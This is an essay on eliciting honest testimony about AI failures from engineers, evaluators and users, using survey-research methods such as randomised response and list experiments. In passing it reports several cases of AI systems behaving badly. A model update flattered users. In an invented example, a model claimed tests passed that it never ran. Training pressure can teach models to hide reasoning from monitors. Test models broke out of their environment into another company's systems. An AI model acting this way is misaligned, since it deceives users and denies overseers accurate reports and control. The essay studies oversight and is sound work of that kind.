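# Getting honest accounts of AI risks and failures from the people who build, run and use the systems

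## Why people's accounts of AI systems go wrong

Evidence about how an AI system behaves comes partly from logs and test scores and partly from people's accounts, which depend on what they saw, how they interpreted it and how much they are willing to tell. Survey researchers, psychologists and accident investigators worked on the problems with such accounts long before language models existed, and they developed most of the useful techniques.

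The people who build, run and use AI systems know different things about them. Engineers who train a model see early versions that never reach the public. Evaluators, who test it for dangerous abilities, know which of their results they distrust. Data contractors write and grade the example answers that a model learns from, and they know which grading instructions made no sense. On-call operators, who step in when a live system fails, know which alarms their team has learnt to ignore. Users try things that nobody thought to test.

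Sometimes these people notice problems that don't show up in tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, but some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and called the launch a mistake. In the spring of 2026, users complained that the programming tool from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had got worse. Anthropic reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. One of the three causes was a bug that had passed human and automated code review, and the company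 credits the users who sent in specific examples with making the fixes possible. Such reports are hard to replace with logs, because engineers can't freely read users' conversations. In explaining an earlier set of faults, Anthropic said that its privacy rules limit when engineers may do so, especially when users have not submitted the conversations as feedback (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*).

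Tests also become less informative once models reach the top scores. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had done so on most of the company's tests of autonomous work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic therefore based its judgement of what its model could do mainly on a survey of 16 members of staff.

### Where the accounts end up

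That survey fed into a risk report, a document in which an AI company argues how large the risk from its models is and gives its evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Each report must cover the threats considered, the evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, the safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company's specialists draft it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. The policy requires outside review only in some cases, chiefly when a model is highly capable and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

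The other place is the incident review, an inquiry after a failure into what happened, who knew what and when, and why nobody prevented it. OpenAI's account of the flattering update is a short example. In a much more serious case in 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, date one of those signs to late May, when an internal team saw some of the activity. Only people can explain what the members of that team thought and whom they told. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report contained essentially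 none of its employees' reasoning.

### From the question to the answer

The usual account of how people answer questions comes from a 1984 paper by the psychologist Roger Tourangeau, collected in Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues' *Background Papers*. Tourangeau divides answering into four steps: understanding the question, retrieving the relevant facts from memory, making a judgement if the question needs one, and choosing what to say. People usually go through all four, although they take short cuts and some settle on an answer before the interviewer has finished speaking. Any step can go wrong even when the others work well.

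In one invented case, an engineer is trying out an early version of a model, saved partway through training. She gives it a programming task and gets back a message that all the tests pass, but the model hasn't run any. She mentions this in the team chat, colleagues adjust the training, and she doesn't see it happen again. Six months later, an outside assessor working through a list of questions asks her whether the model ever behaved deceptively in testing, and she says no.

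An engineer who says that the model never behaved deceptively during testing may have misunderstood the question. "The model" might mean only the version that the company released, or it might include every earlier snapshot. "Testing" might mean only formal evaluations, or it might include informal experiments. "Deceptively" is the most ambiguous of the three, since some people apply it to any misleading output and others want evidence of something like intent. Her answer is true if the terms are read narrowly. Earlier questions can also affect how she reads this one. Tourangeau describes surveys in which people who have just answered specific questions seem to take a general question to cover only what the specific ones left out. If the assessor has just asked about false claims of success, the engineer may assume that "deceptively" now refers to something else. Careful wording prevents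 some of these misunderstandings. A checklist in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a request for the company to confirm that nobody had observed the model trying to make test results misleading, and it specifies that earlier snapshots count.

She may instead have understood the question but been unable to remember the episode. Tourangeau lists four ways this happens, any of which could apply to her. She may have skimmed the transcript so fast that it never reached long-term memory. She may have read so many like it that they merged in her memory; the psychologist Marigold Linton, who spent years testing her own recall of daily life, found such merging of similar events to be a major source of forgetting. The assessor's word "deceptively" may be a poor cue if, in March, she put the episode down to a fault in the test software. Or later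 discussion may have changed her memory of what she saw. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people watched a film of a car accident and then estimated the cars' speed. Those whose question said the cars "smashed into" each other were more than twice as likely to later report broken glass, which was not in the film, as those whose question said "hit". A team write-up calling the episode a formatting glitch could alter the engineer's memory in the same way.

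Even if she recalls the transcript, she still has to decide whether one message amounts to behaviour and whether it came from this model or the one before. People are bad at dating events, and they tend to remember emotionally striking ones as more recent than they were. If the assessor had asked her how often the behaviour occurred, she would probably have judged by how easily examples came to mind, so one lurid transcript could have outweighed fifty dull ones.

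Finally, she may know that the answer is yes and choose to say something else. People leave things out to avoid embarrassment, but they also invent things to avoid disappointing the interviewer. A colleague who senses that the assessor hopes to find a problem might report a vague memory as an incident.

The four steps help more in finding where an answer went wrong than in explaining why. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, accepts that the approach neglected motivation and the social side of an interview. One addition is satisficing, an idea that Robling, Ingledew and colleagues (2010), in *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*, take from the survey researcher Jon Krosnick. Respondents who satisfice settle for an answer that is good enough. They carry out each step carelessly, or skip retrieval and judgement altogether,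 and are more likely to do so when the task is hard or they have little reason to care. An engineer on the thirty-eighth item of a questionnaire, with a release due, may answer no without searching her memory.

### Error, self-deception, shading and lying

The engineer's "no" is an honest error if she misread the question or forgot the event. It is self-deception if she had the evidence, wanted the model to be sound, and came to believe nothing much had happened. She is shading if she answers "nothing that worried us", which is literally defensible, knowing the assessor will take it to mean more than it does. She is lying if she says no while believing the answer is yes.

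Psychologists have some evidence that self-deception differs from deliberate misreporting. In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, Paulhus (1984) analysed questionnaires designed to detect people who describe themselves too favourably. The answers fell into two groups, which he named self-deception and impression management, a conscious effort to look good. When 100 people completed such scales either anonymously or publicly, impression management scores rose most in public. Robling and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that self-deception did not vary with anonymity at all, which is a little stronger than Paulhus's abstract. This research concerns how people rate their own characters, which is quite different from whether an employee will disclose a fault in a product.

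*Can you repeat the question?*, a study of how people respond to sensitive questions, acknowledges that it is hard to tell honest error from deliberate distortion in one person's answer. An exchange between METR and Anthropic presents the same difficulty. METR wanted to know how far training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating reasoning out of that text, where monitors would look for it. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, quotes a statement that there had been internal miscommunications on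 the subject, which became clear only in response to METR's questions. The first answer was probably an honest error. But a company that had deliberately shaded its first answer could have produced the same exchange, and an outsider who has seen only the exchange cannot rule that out.

People shade the truth or lie for several reasons, including wanting to look good and fearing punishment. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that look good to others or to oneself, at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have measured it many times by comparing answers with records, and the results vary a good deal by topic. *More is not always better*, a test of methods for asking sensitive questions, lists embarrassment and fear of sanctions as separate reasons for misreporting. The two reasons can overlap. In a scheme by Tourangeau and Ting Yan, which *Predicting the Effect of Adding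 a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census* summarises, a question can be sensitive because it intrudes or because the answer might reach other people, and the risk of looking bad is a special case of the latter. The difference still matters in practice, because an engineer who is ashamed of having missed a fault needs a tactful interviewer, while one who expects to lose her job needs protection that tact can't provide.

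Loyalty can silence someone who has neither worry. She may be shielding the colleague who approved the snapshot, or a company whose purpose she believes in. She may also keep quiet out of legal caution, because she has signed a confidentiality agreement and isn't sure what it covers. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. The company promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public, and to protect those who report breaches of the policy from retaliation. Employees will presumably weigh any such promise against what they have seen happen to others. In October 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported a public dispute over the dismissal of staff who had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face incident. The two sides disagree about the reasons, but the dismissals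 alone might deter a colleague from speaking to the next investigator. When staff in general come to think that speaking is risky or useless, researchers call the result organisational silence.

### Why one remedy will not do

The most common remedy is to hide who gave an answer, by making it either anonymous or confidential. An answer is anonymous if nobody can link it to the person who gave it, and confidential if someone can but promises not to reveal who it was. A face-to-face interview can be confidential but not anonymous, because the interviewer knows who is answering. Anonymity is also harder to protect in a small group. In a survey of 16 colleagues, one remark about a project may be enough to identify who made it.

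Either protection acts mainly on the last of the four steps. It may help an engineer who knows the answer but fears the consequences to give it honestly, but it doesn't help one who has forgotten the transcript or thinks that early snapshots don't count. It also doesn't guarantee candour. *The Influence of Social Desirability on Sexual Behavior Surveys* (King, 2022) reviews a field that has relied on anonymity to get honest answers, and finds indirect evidence that under-reporting is still common.

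For people who have forgotten, Tourangeau suggests more time, repeated attempts at recall, and personal records such as diaries. For the engineer, those records might be the March chat log and a list of the snapshots she worked on. These aids won't help when a witness remembers what happened but is afraid to say so. If a witness has misunderstood the question, it needs to be reworded, because better memory and stronger protection would still produce accurate answers to the wrong question.

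Interviewers can't simply apply every remedy at once. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that techniques for reducing social desirability bias sometimes fail because they confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. An elaborate assurance of secrecy before a routine question may give an engineer the first hint that the answer is dangerous. It is also risky to guess which step in answering a question has failed. Kent Marquis, in the collection by Tourangeau and colleagues, compared health surveys with records and concluded that simple forgetting is not necessarily the main problem, even though it seems the natural explanation when people leave out events from months ago.

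### What each kind of study can show

The strongest evidence on how much people misreport comes from validation studies, which check each person's answer against a record or a known fact. Because these studies need a record, they cover doctor's visits far better than private doubts about a model. Marquis argued that some study designs mislead about both the size and the direction of the error. For example, a study that checks only people whose records show an event can detect false denials but not false claims that an event occurred. Researchers also cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether the person forgot or lied.

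In a laboratory experiment, researchers know the truth because they staged it, as Loftus and Palmer did with their film. They can also randomly assign people to be asked in different ways, and so learn what effect the way of asking has. But these experiments are less realistic. Much of the memory research that Tourangeau had to draw on tested recall of arbitrary lists after a few minutes. Robling and colleagues make a related complaint about studies of socially desirable answers, where the outcome often meant nothing to the participants, many of them students. Only some laboratory findings hold in real surveys. Longer exposure to something improves memory for it outside the laboratory too, but the classic curve, in which people forget quickly at first and then more slowly, does not always appear there.

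Field studies observe real workers or patients with something at stake, typically by comparing what two groups report under different procedures. Usually nobody knows the true answer, so researchers tend to assume that the procedure that produces more reports is better. That assumption is reasonable for behaviour that people hide, but less so when a procedure might also encourage false reports.

Most of what is known about testimony inside AI companies comes from case reports, such as published reviews, postmortems and journalists' reconstructions. A case report can show that something happens, for instance that a follow-up question overturned a company's first answer, but not how often, because cases in which nobody followed up produce no report. Reviewers also often have limited access. To check Anthropic's written answers in 2025, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them,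 and the company put out an open call for volunteers. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time the review appeared.

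## Surveys checked against records: how much people hide, and what reduces it

Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked recent university graduates about failing grades and other parts of their academic history, then compared the answers with the university's records. They randomly assigned each graduate to answer to a telephone interviewer, to an automated voice on the telephone, or on a web page. Graduates admitted more on the web than to the interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. The results for the automated voice fell in between.

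A web survey might turn up more failed courses because people are franker there, or because graduates who failed courses would rather fill in a form than talk to someone. The records also let the researchers test the second explanation. Kreuter and colleagues point out that most comparisons of survey methods can't separate the two because they have no records to check against.

Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, reviewed survey research and concluded that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation, including whether the person has anything embarrassing to report and how the survey is designed. Psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s had treated the wish to look good as a fairly stable trait, stronger in some people than in others. The later finding is encouraging for anyone who has to question engineers about a model, because the questioner can change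 the survey's design.

### How much people deny

The *Social Desirability Atlas* by Bursztyn and colleagues collects studies in which researchers could compare people's answers with the truth. It distinguishes false denials, where people deny something they did, from false admissions, where people admit to something they didn't do. Careless answering would produce plenty of both, but if people are trying to look good, false denials of bad behaviour should be much more common than false admissions, as the studies show. Among Ugandan firms that had evaded tax, 85% denied it, while only 5% of the firms that hadn't evaded tax said they had. In most of the paper's figures, the rate of false denial is roughly 16 to 30 times the rate of false admission, which is less than the several orders of magnitude that Bursztyn and colleagues claim.

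The figures below, all from Bursztyn and colleagues, are for direct questions with no special technique.

| Behaviour | Had done it | Said they had | Of those who had, share who denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in an online prediction game | 24% | 2% | 90% |
| Tax evasion by firms in Uganda | 43% | 9% | 85% |
| Smoking, among female soldiers | 26% | 19% | 33% |
| Cheating in an online dice game | 4% | 4% | 29% |
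| Not voting in Norwegian general elections | 14% | 11% | 26% |
| Smoking during pregnancy | 15% | 13% | 18% |

In the prediction game, the researchers knew how many people had cheated but not which ones, so the 90% figure depends on extra assumptions, which Bursztyn and colleagues consider very minor.

In the dice game, the survey's total was right even though 29% of the cheats denied cheating. About 4% of players cheated, and about 4% said they had, because false admissions by honest players made up for the cheats' denials. Only roughly 1% of honest players falsely said they had cheated, but they far outnumbered the cheats. Overall, 98% of the answers were correct. A staff survey about a rare fault in a model could look just as accurate and still miss many of the people who had seen the fault.

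The bias is much larger for some topics than for others. In studies where everyone had done the thing in question, 87% of people receiving unemployment benefit said so, compared with 58% of people with a criminal conviction and 25% of people who had committed social security fraud and were asked face to face. Students barely misreported whether they had ever failed a class (29% said yes, and the true figure was 30%), although only 63 students answered. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that people probably underreport crime the most because they have three motives to hide it: fear of material consequences such as prosecution, worry about what other people will think, and reluctance to think badly of themselves. Such studies can include convicts only because they had already been caught, and people whose secret is still safe may have more to lose by telling.

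Which remedy might work depends on why someone hides a fault. Privacy can help someone who fears for her job or reputation, but it does little for someone who can't bear to admit the fault to herself, because she still knows what she is answering. Gentler wording or a reward for accuracy might help her.

Remedies can also backfire by confusing or alarming people. The confusing ones are mainly elaborate methods such as randomised response, in which chance decides which question a person answers. Simple remedies are easy to understand, but they can still alarm people by making a question seem more sensitive.

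### Taking the interviewer away

Removing the interviewer modestly reduces false answers. Bursztyn and colleagues report on a study of Norway's 2019 local elections that randomly assigned people to a telephone interview or a web questionnaire. By telephone, 4.2% falsely said they had voted, compared with 2.8% on the web, a reduction of about a third. The share who had voted but said they hadn't was 0.3% in both groups.

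Asking by computer may not make people franker when they have more at stake. In the study of social security fraud, only 19% of those asked by computer admitted the fraud, compared with 25% of those asked face to face. The groups were small (47 and 99 people) and the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the computer helped. A plausible reason is that these people feared penalties more than an interviewer's disapproval, and a computer records an admission at least as well as an interviewer does.

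### Promising confidentiality

Many surveys open with a promise to keep answers confidential. Singer, von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality assurances and response*, pooled the experiments that had varied this promise. They found that stronger assurances did not generally improve response. When the questions were sensitive, assurances produced a small but statistically significant improvement.

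Assurances of confidentiality can make people less willing to answer. *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau* (Mayer 2002) describes three experiments by Singer, Hippler and Schwarz in which more elaborate assurances made people less willing to take part in surveys on harmless subjects. The experimenters suggested that people took the reassurance as a sign that difficult, unpleasant or embarrassing questions were coming. In a telephone survey by Frey, people who were reminded about confidentiality left more questions unanswered than people who were not. The difference was significant only for questions about income, which suggests that the worst time for a reminder is just before a sensitive question.

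Most of these experiments measured whether people took part or answered. There is less evidence on whether they told the truth, which is much harder to measure. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, people seem more willing to admit to drug use or tax evasion when a survey assures them of anonymity. But in an experiment with games of sharing and trust, hiding the players' identities from the experimenter had no significant effect on what they did.

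People also have to believe the promise of confidentiality. Mayer recounts a publicity campaign for a 1976 census in Camden, New Jersey. About three-fifths of respondents remembered hearing that the law protects census answers, but those who knew this weren't significantly more cooperative. The researchers wondered whether they should have asked who believed it. In a survey that Singer reported in 1984, almost three-quarters of people thought a promise of confidentiality would make others more willing to be interviewed. Of those who disagreed, 44% said this was because nothing guarantees that the promise will be kept. Better-educated people were more likely both to say that a promise makes a difference and to say that it comes with no guarantee. AI engineers probably resemble them, and also know a good deal about how computer systems log activity.

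Mayer advised the Census Bureau to keep assurances clear and brief and to put most of the effort into being trustworthy. For a survey of AI staff, this would mean one or two plain sentences at the start saying who will and won't see the raw answers and when they will be deleted. People can judge these specifics more easily than a general statement that the company takes confidentiality seriously.

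### Forgiving wording

A forgiving question begins with a statement that the embarrassing answer is common or understandable. For example, an assessor who wants to know how carefully evaluators check a model's output could ask whether they read all the transcripts. A forgiving version would begin "Evaluators differ in how many transcripts they have time to read" and then ask how many they read last week.

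The experiments give this technique little support. In a 2012 online experiment with 1,176 people, Näher and Krumpal asked about voting, cheating on a partner, driving under the influence and taking antidepressants. Some people got a plain question, and others got forgiving wording or a context that made the behaviour seem more or less acceptable. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the results did not differ consistently between the versions. People's beliefs about the social norm affected their admissions more strongly and consistently than the wording did. One introductory sentence may be too weak to change such a belief, especially if the respondent has worked for years in a place where people expect to be punished for admitting mistakes.

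Other studies are a little more favourable. Voters gave somewhat more accurate answers about whether they had voted when the list of answers included face-saving options, and supportive wording increased reports of sensitive sexual behaviour. In a study of sexual media use, a forgiving introduction made no difference overall but raised reports among people who scored high on a scale of socially desirable responding. Only the voting study measured accuracy. The other two counted only reports, and a forgiving question can produce false ones. If an assessor tells staff that most teams skip some of their safety checks, a few people may say theirs does too because that seems to be the expected answer.

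Forgiving wording can backfire in the same way as a long promise. One study found it made questions seem more sensitive, particularly to the interviewers. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend an introduction of fewer than 25 words and a question free of moral adjectives such as "responsible". A short, neutral version may still be worth including because it takes almost no effort, but it can't be relied on to get a frightened employee to admit something.

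### Do people tell a machine more?

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites a meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler which found that people disclose more to computers than in traditional formats, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. But a computer questionnaire differs from an interview in several ways at once: nobody else is in the room, nobody is judging the answers as they come, and there is no friendly conversation to draw the person out.

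To isolate the effect of feeling judged, Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 people for a health interview with an animated character. They told some participants that a computer ran the character, and told the others that a person in another room was controlling it while watching and listening. In both groups, a human operator actually controlled the character for some people and software did so for others. Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported being less afraid to disclose things about themselves and trying less hard to make a good impression. Who was really in control made no difference to either measure, so the effect came from what participants believed about an audience.

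The experiment doesn't quite establish that people were "more honest about their symptoms", as the University of Southern California's news site, USC Today, reported. Participants described their own fear and impression management in questionnaires after the interview, and the experimenters didn't compare their answers about their health with medical records. The analysis also left out more than a third of the participants, including everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked whether a computer or a human had been in control. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of the effect of a belief, but an assessor most needs to reach employees who suspect that a human is listening in, and people like them were not in the final sample.

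Language models can now run whole interviews and make up follow-up questions, but the evidence so far that people are franker with them is suggestive at best. *MimiTalk* (2025) reports that people in AI-led interviews spoke more frankly about academic integrity and unethical uses of AI than people in human-led ones. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), which asked about personal finances, crime and violence, most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human interviewer, but only six, all in the second wave of the survey, were more comfortable with the AI. The 66 respondents in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) generally found the AI interview clear and comfortable, but they were more divided about the absence of a human, and about 23% missed having one.

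*Can AI interview?* (Rogers and Carlsen, 2026) reports a small randomised comparison in which 41 university students were interviewed by text chat, some by an AI system and some by people with training but not much experience. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from each student. Answers to single questions were longer with human interviewers, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Only students talking to the AI skipped questions.

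The skipped questions may matter more to an investigator than the extra text. People probably find it easier to ignore a machine's question than a person's, and the question someone skips in an interview about failures could be the important one. Some survey researchers suspect a similar trade-off between missing answers and inaccurate ones, though *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection* calls the evidence for it relatively sparse. A machine may get no answer where an insistent human interviewer might get a false one, but the investigator can at least see which question to ask again.

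Recommendations on using AI interviewers for sensitive topics differ because respondents' comfort, frankness and answer length are all easier to measure than truthfulness. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, lists sensitive topics such as money and sexuality among their promising uses, because respondents may want to look good to a human. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* advises against relying on AI interviews alone for such topics. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) preregistered a test of a related question, whether people give more authentic opinions in text chat than by voice, but did not carry out the analysis and left it to anyone who wants to use the data. Repeating the survey of graduates with a language model as one of the interviewers would settle the main question.

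### When the employer holds the answers

Graduates who admit to a failed course risk brief embarrassment, but an employee who tells her company that she ignored a warning about a model could lose her job, and the company already knows who she is. Bursztyn and colleagues count workplace misconduct among the admissions that can have material consequences. The results for tax evaders and social security fraudsters are therefore probably a better guide to her behaviour than the results for voters, and they suggest that a web form alone won't do much to reduce what she hides.

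Anonymity is also harder to provide at work. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a calculation that postal code, sex and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of the US population. In a company of a few thousand people, team, seniority and year of joining could easily identify someone too. Interviews make this worse, because people reveal who they are through the details of their stories. *Disclose with Care* (2026) reports an experiment in which 188 people told a chatbot about their use of AI in job interviews. Those who could edit their answers with help from an AI left fewer identifying details in them. But when an engineer describes an incident, the identifying details may be the evidence. If only four people had access to the snapshot involved, mentioning it narrows the source to those four. An account that leaves it out, however, is of little use.

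The animated character in the health interviews put people at ease when they thought no human was watching, but staff at an AI company will assume that somebody can read the transcript of an interview with their employer's AI. But an AI interviewer could still have some benefit. Gratch and colleagues describe an older technique in which people hear a question from an interviewer, write the answer on a separate sheet and seal it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way than aloud, even though they know someone will eventually read what they wrote. So a machine might ease embarrassment during the interview even when a person reads the answers later. It is much less likely to ease a fear of dismissal, which depends on that later reading.

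The closest parallel is *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017), a study of service members back from a year in Afghanistan. The service members reported more symptoms to an anonymous virtual interviewer than on the official health form, which goes into their military records, or on an anonymous version of that form. In a second, larger sample, the difference was in the same direction but just missed statistical significance. Because the virtual interview was anonymous, the study can't show that soldiers would confide in a machine that reported to their commanders. An AI company that wanted the same benefit would probably have to let an outside body run the interviews and keep the transcripts.

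Employees also differ from survey respondents in what they report. Nearly all the validation studies ask people about their own conduct, where the flattering answer is obvious. An engineer who says that a model cheated on a test is describing the model's behavior, and she has nothing to confess unless she was responsible for catching it. In a team that prides itself on safety, people may even look good by finding problems, and social desirability bias would then lead them to report too many. The bias could run in opposite directions within one company, with evaluators exaggerating faults that the product team plays down.

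An AI company could measure how often its staff fail to report incidents, because it has logs of some past incidents and knows who worked on them. An outside assessor could ask those people what went wrong during the period of a logged incident and count how many mention it. This wouldn't separate forgetting from concealment. To detect exaggeration, the assessor would also have to ask about periods in which the logs show that nothing happened.

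## Methods that hide the individual answer or reward a truthful one

A promise of confidentiality does little for an engineer who doesn't believe it. According to *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020), people distort an answer when they have somebody in mind who might learn it, think they know which answer that person prefers, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. Randomised response and the list experiment make each answer ambiguous, so even the investigator can't tell what it means. The Bayesian truth serum leaves the answer visible and pays people for being truthful, without checking their answers against any record.

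Suppose an investigator wants to know what share of AI evaluators have seen a safety test result left out of a report.

### Randomised response

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed giving each interviewee a spinner. For example, an AI evaluator could spin it where nobody else can see. With probability p it lands on "I have seen a safety test result left out of a report", and otherwise on "I have never seen a safety test result left out of a report". She says only whether the sentence it landed on is true. A "yes" may come from someone who has seen an omission and landed on the first sentence, or from someone who hasn't and landed on the second.

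If S is the share of evaluators who have seen an omission, the share who say yes, L, will on average be

L = pS + (1 − p)(1 − S)

and the investigator, who knows p and has counted L, can solve for S:

S = (L + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

With p = 0.75, if 150 of 400 evaluators say yes, L is 37.5% and S is (0.375 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 25%.

The choice of p trades privacy against precision. At p = 1 this is an ordinary direct question, and at p = 0.5 the answers contain no information. At p = 0.75 the protection is still limited. If a quarter of evaluators have seen an omission, a "yes" raises the chance that a particular evaluator is one of them from 25% to 50%, and she might not want her manager to think it that likely. Lowering p to 0.6 reduces the 50% to 33% but makes the estimate much less precise.

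The method needs a lot of people even at p = 0.75. When S is 25%, the standard error (roughly, the typical error due to chance) is about 5 percentage points with 400 respondents and 24 points with 16. With 16 respondents, each extra "yes" moves the estimate by 12.5 points, and three or fewer "yes" answers give a negative estimate. Asking the same 16 people directly would give a standard error of 11 points if they all told the truth.

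Warner argued that not everyone will tell the truth when asked directly, and that a noisy estimate can be better than a biased one. Whether it is better depends on the size of the group. If half of the evaluators who had seen an omission denied it when asked directly, the direct question would be off by about 15 points with 16 respondents, counting both bias and chance, compared with 24 for randomised response. With 400 respondents, the direct question would be off by about 13 points and randomised response by only 5, provided that everyone answered honestly when using the spinner. Randomised response could therefore suit a survey of the whole industry, but not of a single team or a group as small as the 16 people in Anthropic's staff survey.

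Later versions replaced the spinner. In the forced-response version, a random draw assigns some people to answer truthfully and others to give a set "yes" or "no". In the unrelated-question version, it assigns some people a harmless question instead. The crosswise model, now the most debated version, needs no randomizing device. The evaluator reads the statement about test results alongside a harmless one, such as "My mother was born in November or December", and says whether her answers to the two are the same or different. Warner's formula still applies, with L as the share who answer "same" and p as the share of people for whom the harmless statement is true, about 16% here. The statement should not be about the evaluator's own birthday, because her employer has that on file.

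### The list experiment

In a list experiment, the investigator randomly divides the evaluators into two groups. One group sees a list of, say, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus the statement about test results. Everyone reports how many statements are true of them, but not which ones. The estimate is the difference between the two averages:

S = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

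If the averages are 2.25 and 2.00, about 25% of evaluators have seen an omission.

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, set out three assumptions behind this calculation. People must be assigned to groups at random, the extra statement must not change how they answer the others, and they must count the sensitive statement honestly. The last assumption is less likely to hold for anyone to whom all four harmless statements apply, because a count of five would reveal that the sensitive one applies too. If each harmless statement were independently true of half the staff, about 6% would be in that position. A company that could look up the harmless facts could work out everyone's answer to the sensitive statement, so it is better to ask about novels and football matches than about job titles or length of service.

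*When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) adds that researchers have to assume the same answer is the sensitive one for everyone. This may not hold in an AI company, where an evaluator might be proud of spotting an omission that a product manager would rather hide.

A list experiment can be much noisier than Warner's spinner at p = 0.75, and nearly as noisy as it is at p = 0.6. The standard errors below are in percentage points, for a true share of 25%, and assume that everyone follows the instructions honestly. The list experiment is the one with four independent statements, with respondents split equally between the two groups.

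| Method | 16 respondents | 400 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 11 | 2 |
| Crosswise model, mother's birthday | 17 | 3 |
| Randomised response, p = 0.75 | 24 | 5 |
| Randomised response, p = 0.6 | 62 | 12 |
| List experiment | 52 | 10 |

The crosswise model is more precise than the spinner here because it protects people less. If an evaluator answers "different", the chance that she has seen an omission rises from 25% to 64%, although she may not notice how much her answer reveals. Careful design can make list experiments less noisy, for instance by choosing harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. But Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that the bias in direct answers is typically under 10 percentage points. They concluded that list experiments of the usual size are far less accurate than direct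 questions, even if they remove that bias completely.

### Do people answer more truthfully?

Early validation studies were fairly encouraging. *More than random responding* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2022) describes a meta-analysis that included six studies in which researchers knew the true figure. Randomised response gave estimates substantially closer to that figure than direct questions did, though they were still too low. Most other tests had no true figure to compare with, so researchers took more admissions as a sign of more truthful answers. The crosswise model did well by that standard on topics such as plagiarism and tax evasion.

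Höglinger and Jann's *More is not always better* showed that this standard can mislead. They ran the prediction game and the dice game described earlier, in which about 6,000 online workers could win a $2 bonus by lying. They then asked the players whether they had reported honestly, either directly or by the forced-response, unrelated-question or crosswise method. In the prediction game, where cheats could not be caught, the crosswise model raised the share of cheats who admitted it from 10% to 28%. The forced-response and unrelated-question methods made no significant difference.

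But the crosswise model also counted about 11% of the honest players as cheats. Honest players outnumbered cheats by about three to one, so more than half of the model's estimated total came from people who hadn't cheated. That total, about 15%, was still the closest of any method to the true rate of about 25%, so a researcher who knew the true rate but not who had cheated would have picked the crosswise model as the best. In the dice game, where players could see that the computer might have recorded their roll, the crosswise model overestimated the total by about 8 points. Cheats in that game were also less likely to admit cheating under every indirect method than when asked directly, although those differences could be due to chance. Höglinger and Jann suggest that hiding individual answers also makes it safer to lie.

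Other researchers have found false admissions by asking about things that almost nobody has experienced. Wolter and Diekmann (2020) list several cases in *False Positives and the "More-is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*. Crosswise surveys implied that 8% of people had received a donated organ and that 5% had had Chagas disease, a rare infection. A list experiment implied that 12% of respondents had been invited to dinner with the prime minister of Singapore.

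One likely cause is that some people misunderstand the instructions or don't bother with them, and choose an answer at random. Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2024), in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering*, show that this pulls the estimate towards 50%. If a share g of respondents answer at random, the expected error is

g × (0.5 − S)

In earlier studies, between 2% and 19% of respondents admitted answering a crosswise question at random. If 10% of evaluators did so and only 2% had ever seen a result left out, the estimate would be nearly 7%, which could start a scandal at a company where very little had gone wrong.

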